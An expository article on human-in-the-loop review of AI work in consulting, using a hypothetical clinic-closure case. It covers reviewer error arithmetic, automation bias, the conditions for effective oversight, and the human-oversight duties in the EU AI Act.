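# Human-in-the-Loop AI in Consulting and Other High-Stakes Professional Work

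## What a human in the loop is and what consulting-type work asks of one

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect, by approving it, correcting it or making a decision. For example, a radiologist signs a scan report that software drafted, a loan officer confirms a refusal, or a consulting partner signs a client report. Hospitals, banks and consulting firms that use AI for consequential work commonly promise to have such a person, assuming the person will make the result better, or at least safer. Whether that assumption holds depends a good deal on what the person is there to do, which the term does little to specify.

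*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to engineering diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which sensors report to a controller, the controller instructs the motors, and the motors change what the sensors pick up next. Engineers could extend that circuit to run through an operator, who was then literally in the loop. Most AI decision systems have no such return path. They take in information from many places and produce a decision, but nothing routinely comes back. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds three older traditions behind the current phrase. In aviation the human prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises the strike, and in machine learning the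 human's corrections become training data. A professional who approves an AI system's work today may be doing all three at once.

### In, on and over the loop

The main arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference. If no output can take effect without the person, they are a gate and are in the loop. If the output takes effect anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it, they are a switch and are on the loop. A widely used scale of automation places a machine that acts once someone approves next to one that acts unless someone objects within a minute, but only the second acts if the person does nothing. By these definitions, a person whose signature is mandatory is in the loop even if they sign carelessly.

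A person over the loop sets limits before the system runs or reviews its record afterwards, but does not intervene in individual decisions. Baum and Laux have no separate category for this and count both activities as being on the loop. "Human in command" is a related but looser term. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use it for ultimate authority over a system, but their example is a researcher who approves or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks very much like a gate.

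One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes and picks its own route unless the driver objects. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, although a human may have set the braking thresholds beforehand. One therefore has to ask whether a human is in the loop for a particular decision, since it makes little sense to ask this about the whole system.

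A person can also be in the loop without providing oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as anyone involved in a single decision made together with an algorithm. They include people with no useful influence because they want to examine laws that put people in that position without equipping them for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reserve "oversight" for a deliberate, assigned activity in which people monitor a system and intervene, and which works only if it makes harm less frequent or less severe. Baum and Laux go further and place true oversight on the loop rather than in it, because a person the process needs in order to run is part of it and badly placed to judge it from outside. This is awkward for professional work, where the person who completes the product usually also checks it. Baum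 and Laux accept that sometimes nobody else is available, and suggest that someone independent should then look for patterns across many cases.

### Deciding, approving and supervising

People use "human in the loop" for three jobs that differ in what the human sees and has to do.

Deciding with AI advice is the oldest form of human-in-the-loop work. The system supplies a score or a classification, and the person makes the decision. A judge who reads a risk score before sentencing, for example, also has the file, the hearing and the law to go on. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) explain why this division of labour can work. The tool does one defined task with a known error rate, and the person only has to judge whether its output makes sense alongside everything else they know, without checking its workings.

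Approving AI drafts differs because the system produces the analysis itself, in finished prose. Relins and Birks argue that this kind of review defeats its own purpose. To spot an error in an analysis, the reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the draft unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the labour the draft was supposed to save. The dilemma is real but slightly overstated, because some errors can be found without redoing the analysis. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source in a minute without repeating the search that found it, and a single known fact can rule out a recommendation. Relins and Birks also raise a harder problem that such quick checks will not find: a draft with no false sentences can still mislead through what it omits or how it frames the rest.

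An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as search, files and code, and its supervisor follows the work as it happens. Mitchell and colleagues describe plans, searches, file changes and permission requests as arriving faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Frequent requests also cause what they call approval fatigue, in which people keep approving but stop paying close attention. But supervising an agent, unlike reviewing a finished draft, gives a person the chance to steer the work. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), users can do more than fix errors along the way, such as contributing their context, preferences and expertise.

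By late 2026, reviewers are often checking a whole project. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 11 real professional projects, rebuilt with the help of 13 domain experts, including a strategy project, a refinancing and a financial due diligence. Each agent started from a brief and kept working in the same set of files while new material and client comments arrived. The projects called for 150 subtasks and 111 final documents. The best system scored 65 out of 100 on the final packages, and the leading models in that test already have stronger successors. The pattern of errors matters more to a reviewer than the score. In one package, the closing memo and the task register disagreed about what was holding the project up, which a reviewer could notice only by comparing the two. Because the agents built on their own earlier files, an early mistake could also carry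 through several documents that agreed with one another, and a check for consistency would miss it.

### What marks consulting-type work

Consulting-type work means advising a client on an ill-defined problem with several affected parties, contested goals and no correct answer to check against. Management consultants, policy advisers and planners all do it.

In a hypothetical case, a health authority runs three clinics, believes it can pay for only two, and hires a consultancy to advise on which one to close. An AI agent collects attendance figures, staffing costs, building surveys and travel times, reads the minutes of past meetings, and drafts a sixty-page report that recommends closing the smallest clinic, which costs the most per visit. A consultant must sign the report before it goes to the authority, so she is in the loop.

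Her problem is ill-defined because the question itself is open. The authority asked which clinic to close, but perhaps all three could open on fewer days, or two could share a building, and somebody has to decide whether to raise these options. The goals also conflict. Saving money, keeping journeys short, letting chronically ill patients stay with a doctor who knows them and protecting jobs all matter, and the parties have no agreed way to trade one against another.

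Feedback on a consultant's advice comes late or not at all. A rise in missed appointments may take years to show, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a different clinic had closed. The consultant may sign fifty such reports and learn very little about which gave good advice, whereas a radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether a reading was right.

As the client, the authority's board must vote on the recommendation, defend it in public and carry it out, so advice the board cannot explain may fail even if the analysis is sound. Patients and clinic staff have the most to lose, but they are not present when the consultant and client review the draft.

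Relins and Birks make part of this point about open-ended AI text in general. They say its fitness for use depends on its factual soundness, completeness, framing and relevance, and how much each matters varies with the task and the user. The clinic case is even harder because the parties would disagree about the right outcome even if they agreed on every fact in the report.

### What the consultant is there to do

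Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may want a human in the loop to play. They wrote for regulators, and many of their examples concern decisions about one person at a time, but the list also fits a professional's sign-off quite well. It is useful because different roles call for different powers. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone who is there to explain a decision needs to know how it was made and may not need the power to change it. Five purposes matter most for the reviewer, the professional who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it.

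The most obvious purpose of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, where an audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, against 44% of those that a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not show how much the reviewers helped, and a 44% error rate is still high. A consultant catches errors by tracing the figures back to their sources and redoing the calculations the recommendation depends on, which requires the agent's working files as well as the report.

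A human in the loop can supply facts the system lacks, which Crootof and colleagues call situational correction. In their example, a system estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A consultant's equivalent is contextual knowledge, meaning relevant facts about the client, place or people that she has and the AI's input lacks. Suppose attendance at the smallest clinic fell because a doctor's post stood empty for a year, and the bus to the next clinic stops running in spring. If neither fact is in the files, she won't find it in the draft, however closely she reads. She has to have visited the clinic or talked to someone who works there.

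Weighing values fits the list less well. The nearest role is bias correction, which covers conclusions that may be statistically accurate but still reflect a systemic bias contrary to social values. If the authority neglected one district for decades, low attendance there will make its clinic look like the natural one to close. The consultant should catch that. But even after she has dealt with every such bias, the choice between a cheaper service and a nearer one remains, and she has no mandate to make it for the board. She can show the board that the choice exists, so that it decides knowingly instead of accepting whatever the weights in the agent's scoring table imply.

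Giving reasons to those affected combines two of the roles, which Crootof and colleagues call justificatory and dignitary. People who lose something want grounds they can contest, and some hold that a person deserves to have another person consider their case. The evidence Crootof and colleagues cite is modest. In a 2021 study, people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them, though where the data came from mattered far more to them than who or what decided. To give reasons, the consultant must understand the recommendation well enough to answer a patient at a public meeting. She cannot simply repeat the agent's explanation because, as Relins and Birks point out, a language model's stated reasons often do not reflect what produced its answer.

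Crootof and colleagues argue that a human can legitimately carry responsibility when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the human becomes a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" that takes the blame to protect the system and the people who built, bought or deployed it. If the consultant's firm gives her one afternoon to review sixty pages and expects no changes, her signature does little beyond determining who gets blamed, whatever legal duties it carries.

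The remaining roles are easy to overlook in an office. A human may be there to take over when the system fails, to slow the process down, or to translate between the system and its users. Others may be there to protect a job or to show that somebody did something. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals often present protecting their jobs as correcting errors, and a consultancy that bills for review has the same temptation.

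These purposes can also conflict. A consultant who expects blame for every change she makes to the draft has a reason to leave it unchanged, even when she knows something the agent doesn't. A consultant who speaks up for absent patients may produce a report that the board finds harder to act on.

### How to tell whether the review helped

In research on reviewers, an override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation, whether that decision is right or wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. If the consultant has notes from her visit about the empty doctor's post and signs anyway, that may well be automation bias. But if nobody told her about the post, the evidence wasn't available to her. She lacked contextual knowledge, and a warning not to trust the AI too much would not have helped.

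A person and an AI achieve augmentation when they do better together than the person alone, and synergy when they do better together than either one alone. Suppose a reviewer alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, the AI alone gets 80, and the two together get 70. This is augmentation but not synergy. A firm could truthfully advertise that AI improved its staff's work, even though the AI alone would have got ten more cases right. Gaube and colleagues treat synergy as the most demanding standard of effective oversight, above taking over when the system fails and above detecting its errors.

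Claims of augmentation or synergy depend on counting right answers, which nobody can do for the clinic question. Anyone making either claim there first has to decide whether to judge the advice by the board's assessment, that of other consultants, or that of the patients who lose their clinic.

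## The theory of when a human reviewer improves a decision

When a task has right answers, simple arithmetic shows whether a reviewer helps, but organisations often skip it. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) observes that decision-makers tend to treat a layer of human oversight as a safe harbour. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not guarantee better outcomes. A reviewer who can change the system's outputs can even make results worse by replacing right answers with wrong ones.

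### The basic condition

Suppose an AI system errs with probability e. When its output is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects it with probability d. When its output is right, she overrides it anyway with probability f and so makes it wrong. A wrong final result can come about because the AI erred and she missed it, with probability e(1 − d), or because the AI was right and she spoiled it, with probability (1 − e)f. Together these give

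combined error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer the error rate is simply e, so review helps only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds.

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs can improve or worsen the results, depending on how often the AI errs. If the AI errs 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 and leaves 40, but also spoils 45 of the 900 correct outputs. That makes 85 wrong results instead of 100, so the review helps. If the AI errs only 2% of the time, the reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 errors and leaves 8, but spoils 49 of the 980 correct outputs. That makes 57 wrong results, nearly three times as many as the AI would have produced alone.

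| AI error rate | Error rate after her review | Wrong-override rate she must stay below to help, if she still catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.75% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 0.6% |

The reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate, e, equals f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors she fixes and f is the share of correct outputs she spoils. For her, that is about 7.7%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil, so she would need to catch a larger share of errors or override fewer correct outputs. Even catching every error may not be enough. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who did so but still overrode 5% of correct outputs would fix 20 outputs in every 1,000 and spoil 49.

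The condition assumes that she corrects every error she catches, which is optimistic because people can recognize that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence, showing some of them the model's two candidate answers. When the model was wrong, 61% of these people adopted its suggestion, and those who rejected it reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. If the reviewer above corrected only half of the errors she noticed, her review would raise a 10% error rate to 11.5%.

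The condition also counts all mistakes equally. At the 2% error rate she corrects 12 outputs and spoils 49, but her review could still be worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about four times as much as a spoiled output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the cost of review to the comparison, so that review is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of error by more than its cost divided by the loss from an error. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 8.5% is therefore worth £100 of her time when an error costs £10,000, but not when it costs £5,000. This means no single confidence threshold for sending work to a human suits every task.

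Total harm can also grow while the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews three times as many applications because AI helps people develop products faster. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%. Likewise, a consultancy that uses AI to sign three times as many reports would sign 50% more faulty ones even if it halved its error rate.

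### Sensitivity and the threshold for intervening

The two rates d and f are linked, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also spoils more correct work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses reviewers using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell errors from correct outputs, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives. Response bias amounts to a threshold for intervening.

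The standard calculation converts each rate into a distance on the normal curve, written Z, and takes the difference:

sensitivity = Z(d) − Z(f)

For the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. We can find her best threshold by holding this sensitivity fixed and assuming that the evidence follows normal curves of equal spread and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, the best threshold lowers the combined error from 8.5% to 7.4%. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, she should override so rarely that she catches only about 14% of the errors and spoils roughly one correct output in 740, which gives a combined error of 1.86%.

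So extreme caution stops her from doing harm, but her employer would then be paying for review that lowers a 2% error rate by only about a seventh of a percentage point. To contribute more, she has to become more sensitive, through better information, more skill or outputs that are easier to check.

An AI recommendation can also shift a reviewer's threshold without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 lay participants whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, either unaided or with various kinds of support from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people without AI, a shift that a firm tracking only accuracy would have missed. People who explored the evidence without a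 recommendation needed about as much as those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present but were no less prone to the shift. The word task was far from client work, though, and none of the participants was reviewing in their own profession.

### What rare errors do to the reviewer

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but this section has so far assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of errors however rare they are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including mock baggage screening and medical images. When targets were rare, searchers required much more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. Earlier experiments had raised miss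 rates from 10% to 30–40% solely by making targets rarer. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may inflate the average.

Some of this shift is sensible, because the calculation above also gives a higher threshold when errors are rare, provided both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The shift becomes dangerous when a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, as it is with a tumour. Not all misses come from a higher threshold, however. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which advice to be more suspicious would do little to prevent.

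These results carry over only loosely to reviewing an AI's work, which involves reading and reasoning as well as looking. A closer case is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a failure was visible, but they often missed defects that the available checks did not reveal, and felt highly confident while doing so. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one recalled that a citation to a non-existent article had led them to check more carefully. The interviews did not establish how long such renewed attention lasts.

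Even a reviewer who never gets bored may have good reason to check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error would take to deal with later. In the worked example, an existing error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if missed. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the reviewer checks just enough to let errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, so a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the final error rate. She catches about 92% of errors when the AI errs 10% of the time, but only about 58% when it errs 2% of the time.

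Lijo's model assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct draft, so it overstates her value. Its most useful result is that trusting the AI too much can do more harm than trusting it too little. If the AI errs 10% of the time and she believes it errs 1% of the time, she saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors do enough damage later to leave a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Distrusting the AI by a factor of ten loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Lijo did not test whether people would respond as sharply.

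Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion from a model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI improves their joint output. If they underrate it, the output still rises, but more slowly. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers the joint output. Both models are theoretical, and in both, too much trust does more damage than too little.

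Reviewers seldom bear the later consequences of a mistake themselves, so an employer has to pay them to be careful. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare. Under a simple bonus per correct output, it must grow at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate, so cutting that rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the minimum by ten. This happens because someone who approves everything is already right almost every time and collects almost every bonus. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises earlier work on the same problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which concludes that a rational firm might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues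 propose planting known errors and rewarding reviewers who find them, which ties pay to vigilance however rarely the AI errs.

Adding a second reviewer works well if the two reviewers miss different errors. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all see few errors tend to develop the same bias, so they miss the same ones and a second reviewer helps less than one would hope.

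### What contextual knowledge is worth

Even if a better AI needs a better reviewer, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be worth having. The clinic case shows this. So that we can count right answers, we replace the question of which clinic to close with a narrower one, whether attendance at a given clinic will recover within a year.

Suppose an AI agent makes this forecast for 100 clinics and gets 90 right, while the consultant, working alone, would get 68 right. At ten of the clinics, however, she knows something that isn't in the files. For example, she might know that attendance fell because a doctor's post was vacant, and that a new doctor has just arrived. The agent interprets the fall as a loss of demand, so it gets only four of these ten right, while she gets eight. At the other 90, the agent gets 86 right and she would get 60. If she overrides the agent only at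 those ten clinics, they get 94 right together, which is synergy because it beats both the agent's 90 and her 68.

More generally, let k be the share of cases in which she has a relevant fact that the AI lacks. Let a be her accuracy in those cases and b the AI's. If she leaves everything else alone, her review changes the overall accuracy by

k(a − b)

which here is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4), or four percentage points. Her accuracy on the other ninety clinics does not enter into it. In the terms of the basic condition, she corrects five of the agent's ten errors and spoils one of its 90 correct forecasts, so d is 50% and f is 1.1%. She catches fewer errors than the reviewer in the earlier example and still leaves a lower combined error, 6% against 8.5%, because she overrides only when she has a specific reason.

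This advantage can survive improvements in the AI, because better reasoning does not supply a fact that nobody wrote down. If a new version made no mistakes on the other ninety clinics, the agent alone would get 94 right and the pair 98, so she would still add four. But she can easily lose this advantage by overriding the agent on hunches at those ninety clinics. Each such override loses about 0.29 correct forecasts on average, so fourteen would cancel the gain from her local knowledge.

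The consultant's errors therefore need to differ from the AI's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about human-AI pairs in general, and says they are most dangerous when their errors become correlated, as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. A consultant who knows a clinic only from the agent's draft has the same blind spots as the agent.

If she knows about the new doctor, she should often add that fact to the agent's files and rerun the analysis instead of correcting the draft herself, because rerunning it would also carry the correction through the rest of the report. The agent would still depend on her for the fact, but she would supply it before the draft is written, not while reviewing it. Review remains useful for facts whose relevance she recognises only after seeing the draft's conclusions.

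### Four conditions, applied to the consultant

The arithmetic shows how well a reviewer must perform, but not what enables her to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the aim of reducing risk and argue that four things are each necessary, and together enough, for a person to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The consultant who has one afternoon to sign the sixty-page clinic report is a good test of these conditions.

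Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The reviewer formally has this power because the report cannot go out without her signature. But Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. Her power to refuse is a pseudo-option if her firm has already told the board which clinic will close, or would ask a colleague to sign instead. She has real power if she can change the recommendation, delay the report or have the agent do more work, and if the firm will accept the consequences.

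Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are, what she can do about them and what effect that would have. Sterz and colleagues note that some risks cannot be judged without social or cultural knowledge, which in the clinic case might include why older patients distrust the hospital across town. The report alone gives her poor access. An afternoon is probably long enough for her to check the main calculations in the agent's working files, but not to visit the clinic as well.

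Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues say a job fails this condition if it is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, so the fault can lie in the job as well as in the person. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave such a job to four groups of three domain experts, who had twenty minutes to check an AI grader's marks on 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A consultant reading page 45 of a fluent report at the end of a long week may be in much the same state.

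Fitting intentions means wanting to do what the role requires. She faces what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. As the reviewer, she should look for reasons to doubt the report, but as the consultant responsible for the project, she wants to finish it on budget and please the client. Having to justify her conduct may make her more careful, but if she must file an explanation for every override and not for approvals, she may approve things she doubts.

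In the error model, access and self-control determine how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct work, causal power determines whether an error she has noticed gets corrected, and her intentions affect where she sets her threshold. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A consultant who could not have known about the empty post is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, regardless of what her signature means under her contract.

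The account's weakness is its vagueness. Access must be "sufficient" and intentions "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave both terms open because contexts differ. A firm can use the four conditions to decide what to look for, but not to determine whether an afternoon of review is enough.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these conditions become harder to meet as machines improve. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to step in when conditions are unusual and the designers could not solve the problem. But an operator who only watches gets little practice at running the process and loses track of its current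 state.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. They cite reports of fading skills among people who use AI heavily, and note that newcomers may never acquire the skills. In a consultancy, junior staff have traditionally learned the business by building the attendance tables and travel-time models themselves. The work was tedious, but it taught them to recognize strange numbers. If an agent builds the tables from now on, consultants in 2035 may sign reports without ever having built such a table themselves.

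As the AI's error rate falls, the reviewer must catch a larger share of errors or override correct outputs less often to keep improving decisions. The easy errors also disappear first, so the ones left are harder to catch, and the reviewer has had less practice at catching them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how a model given a specific task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported. A person who trusts the model to spot hazards is badly placed to notice the omission. For example, an agent asked to compare three clinics on cost might well leave out a line in the minutes about the bus service.

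Bainbridge's argument depends on the person losing practice, which is not inevitable. A firm can have its consultants do some projects by hand, much as airlines have pilots practise in simulators. The argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of knowledge than to others. A consultant may get worse at building travel-time models but, if she keeps visiting clinics, she will keep the contextual knowledge that makes her useful beside a better AI.

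### Where no output is correct

The error model assumes that outputs can be classed as right or wrong. When people disagree about the goals, e, d and f have no agreed values. Suppose the consultant changes the agent's recommendation from closing the smallest clinic to opening all three on fewer days. Someone who cares most about savings would count this as a wrong override and add it to f, while a patient without a car would count it as a caught error and add it to d.

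Langer and colleagues face this problem when they extend signal detection from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. They argue that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A firm can then use the model to measure how well its reviewers detect departures from that standard. But the model doesn't determine which standard to choose, and in consulting that is often what the client has to decide.

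Such a review has to be judged partly by its reasons, which the people who lose by the decision must be able to challenge. It also has to be judged by its procedure, meaning whether she looked for options outside the original question, whether anyone asked the patients and staff, and whether the report shows the board where the result depends on a value judgement. If the smallest clinic closes when journey times carry 20% of the weight in the agent's scoring table but stays open when they carry 35%, she should tell the board instead of quietly picking a number. The decision also needs legitimacy, so the trade-off must be settled by someone with the standing to do so, which here is the board. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework covers oversight in general, list the legitimacy of human oversight as an open challenge.

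The error model still applies alongside these standards, because much of a consulting report can be right or wrong, such as whether the bus stops running in spring. Even a fair consultation would mislead the people it was meant to include if it used the wrong timetable. The standards are also needed, because a report with accurate figures could still leave the board unaware that it had a choice.

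## What law and professional rules require of human oversight

Lawmakers have turned several of the conditions for good review into legal duties. The most detailed are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on selling and using AI systems, and apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, which puts a system on the market, must make oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must assign suitable people to oversee it. A consultancy that buys an AI agent for client work would normally be a deployer.

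These duties probably don't apply to the clinic report, for reasons explained later, but they would apply to a follow-up job like this one. Suppose the health authority is in Ireland, its board votes to close the smallest clinic, and the authority asks the consultancy to use an AI system to rank the clinic's staff for redundancy.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

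The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The consultant would want to know, for example, if the provider had never tested the ranking on part-time nurses. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the provider's technical documentation must state the expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups. With those figures she could at least estimate how many errors to look for.

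They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. Read literally, the provision requires awareness of the bias but does not require anyone to reduce it.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, which for the consultant includes knowing whether a score of 0.7 is a probability or a position in the ranking. The fourth is to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She does not have to use this power, so a reviewer who never overrides anything may still satisfy the Article.

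Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system safely, using a stop button or something similar. This would matter a lot if an agent were already emailing staff about their interviews, but very little once it had delivered a finished ranking.

A person on the loop could exercise all five abilities. Article 14 requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

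The Article does not set the share of errors an overseer must catch or limit how many correct outputs she may change to wrong ones. It does require that the consultant be able to override the ranking. Experiments and workplace records are needed to determine whether people with that power make better decisions.

### What the deployer has to do

The 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements come close to the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but omit fitting intentions. The text doesn't mention time either, although one could argue that a consultant with only one afternoon lacks the necessary support.

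Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and, so far as they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The duty over input data may matter more than the review. If the staff files record a nurse's absences but not that she was covering shifts at another clinic, the consultant can correct the files before the system ranks anyone.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The logs could later be used as evidence about the reviewer, since Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts might examine the time stamps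 on her decisions for signs of inattention.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the Act explicitly requires only the provider to address automation bias, even though workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls, also contribute to it. They argue that deployers should share the duty, because the training necessary under Article 26 depends on what Article 14 requires of the overseer. This reading is plausible, but a court could take a narrower one.

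### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include staff decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

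If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Providers revise AI products so often that the exemption may not last long in practice, but a consultancy could still be using an exempt system well into 2028.

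Every deployer must already take measures to support the development of AI literacy among its staff, however low the risk. The Act originally required deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the Omnibus relaxed this duty. The Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms.

### Why much consulting work falls outside

Annex III of the Act defines high risk by specific uses, not by how much depends on the decision. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive. Several of the uses concern only the assessment of individual people.

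The copy of *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has no entry for management advice. Applied to tasks that a consultancy might do for the health authority, the list gives these results:

| Task for the AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend which clinic to close | Probably not | No listed use covers advice on how to organise services |
| Rank staff for redundancy | Yes, in principle | The list includes decisions on ending employment |
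| Assess which patients qualify for publicly funded home care | Yes, in principle | The list includes eligibility for essential public services, and covers contractors working for the authority |
| Assess whether a supplier company is creditworthy | No | The credit entry covers natural persons only |

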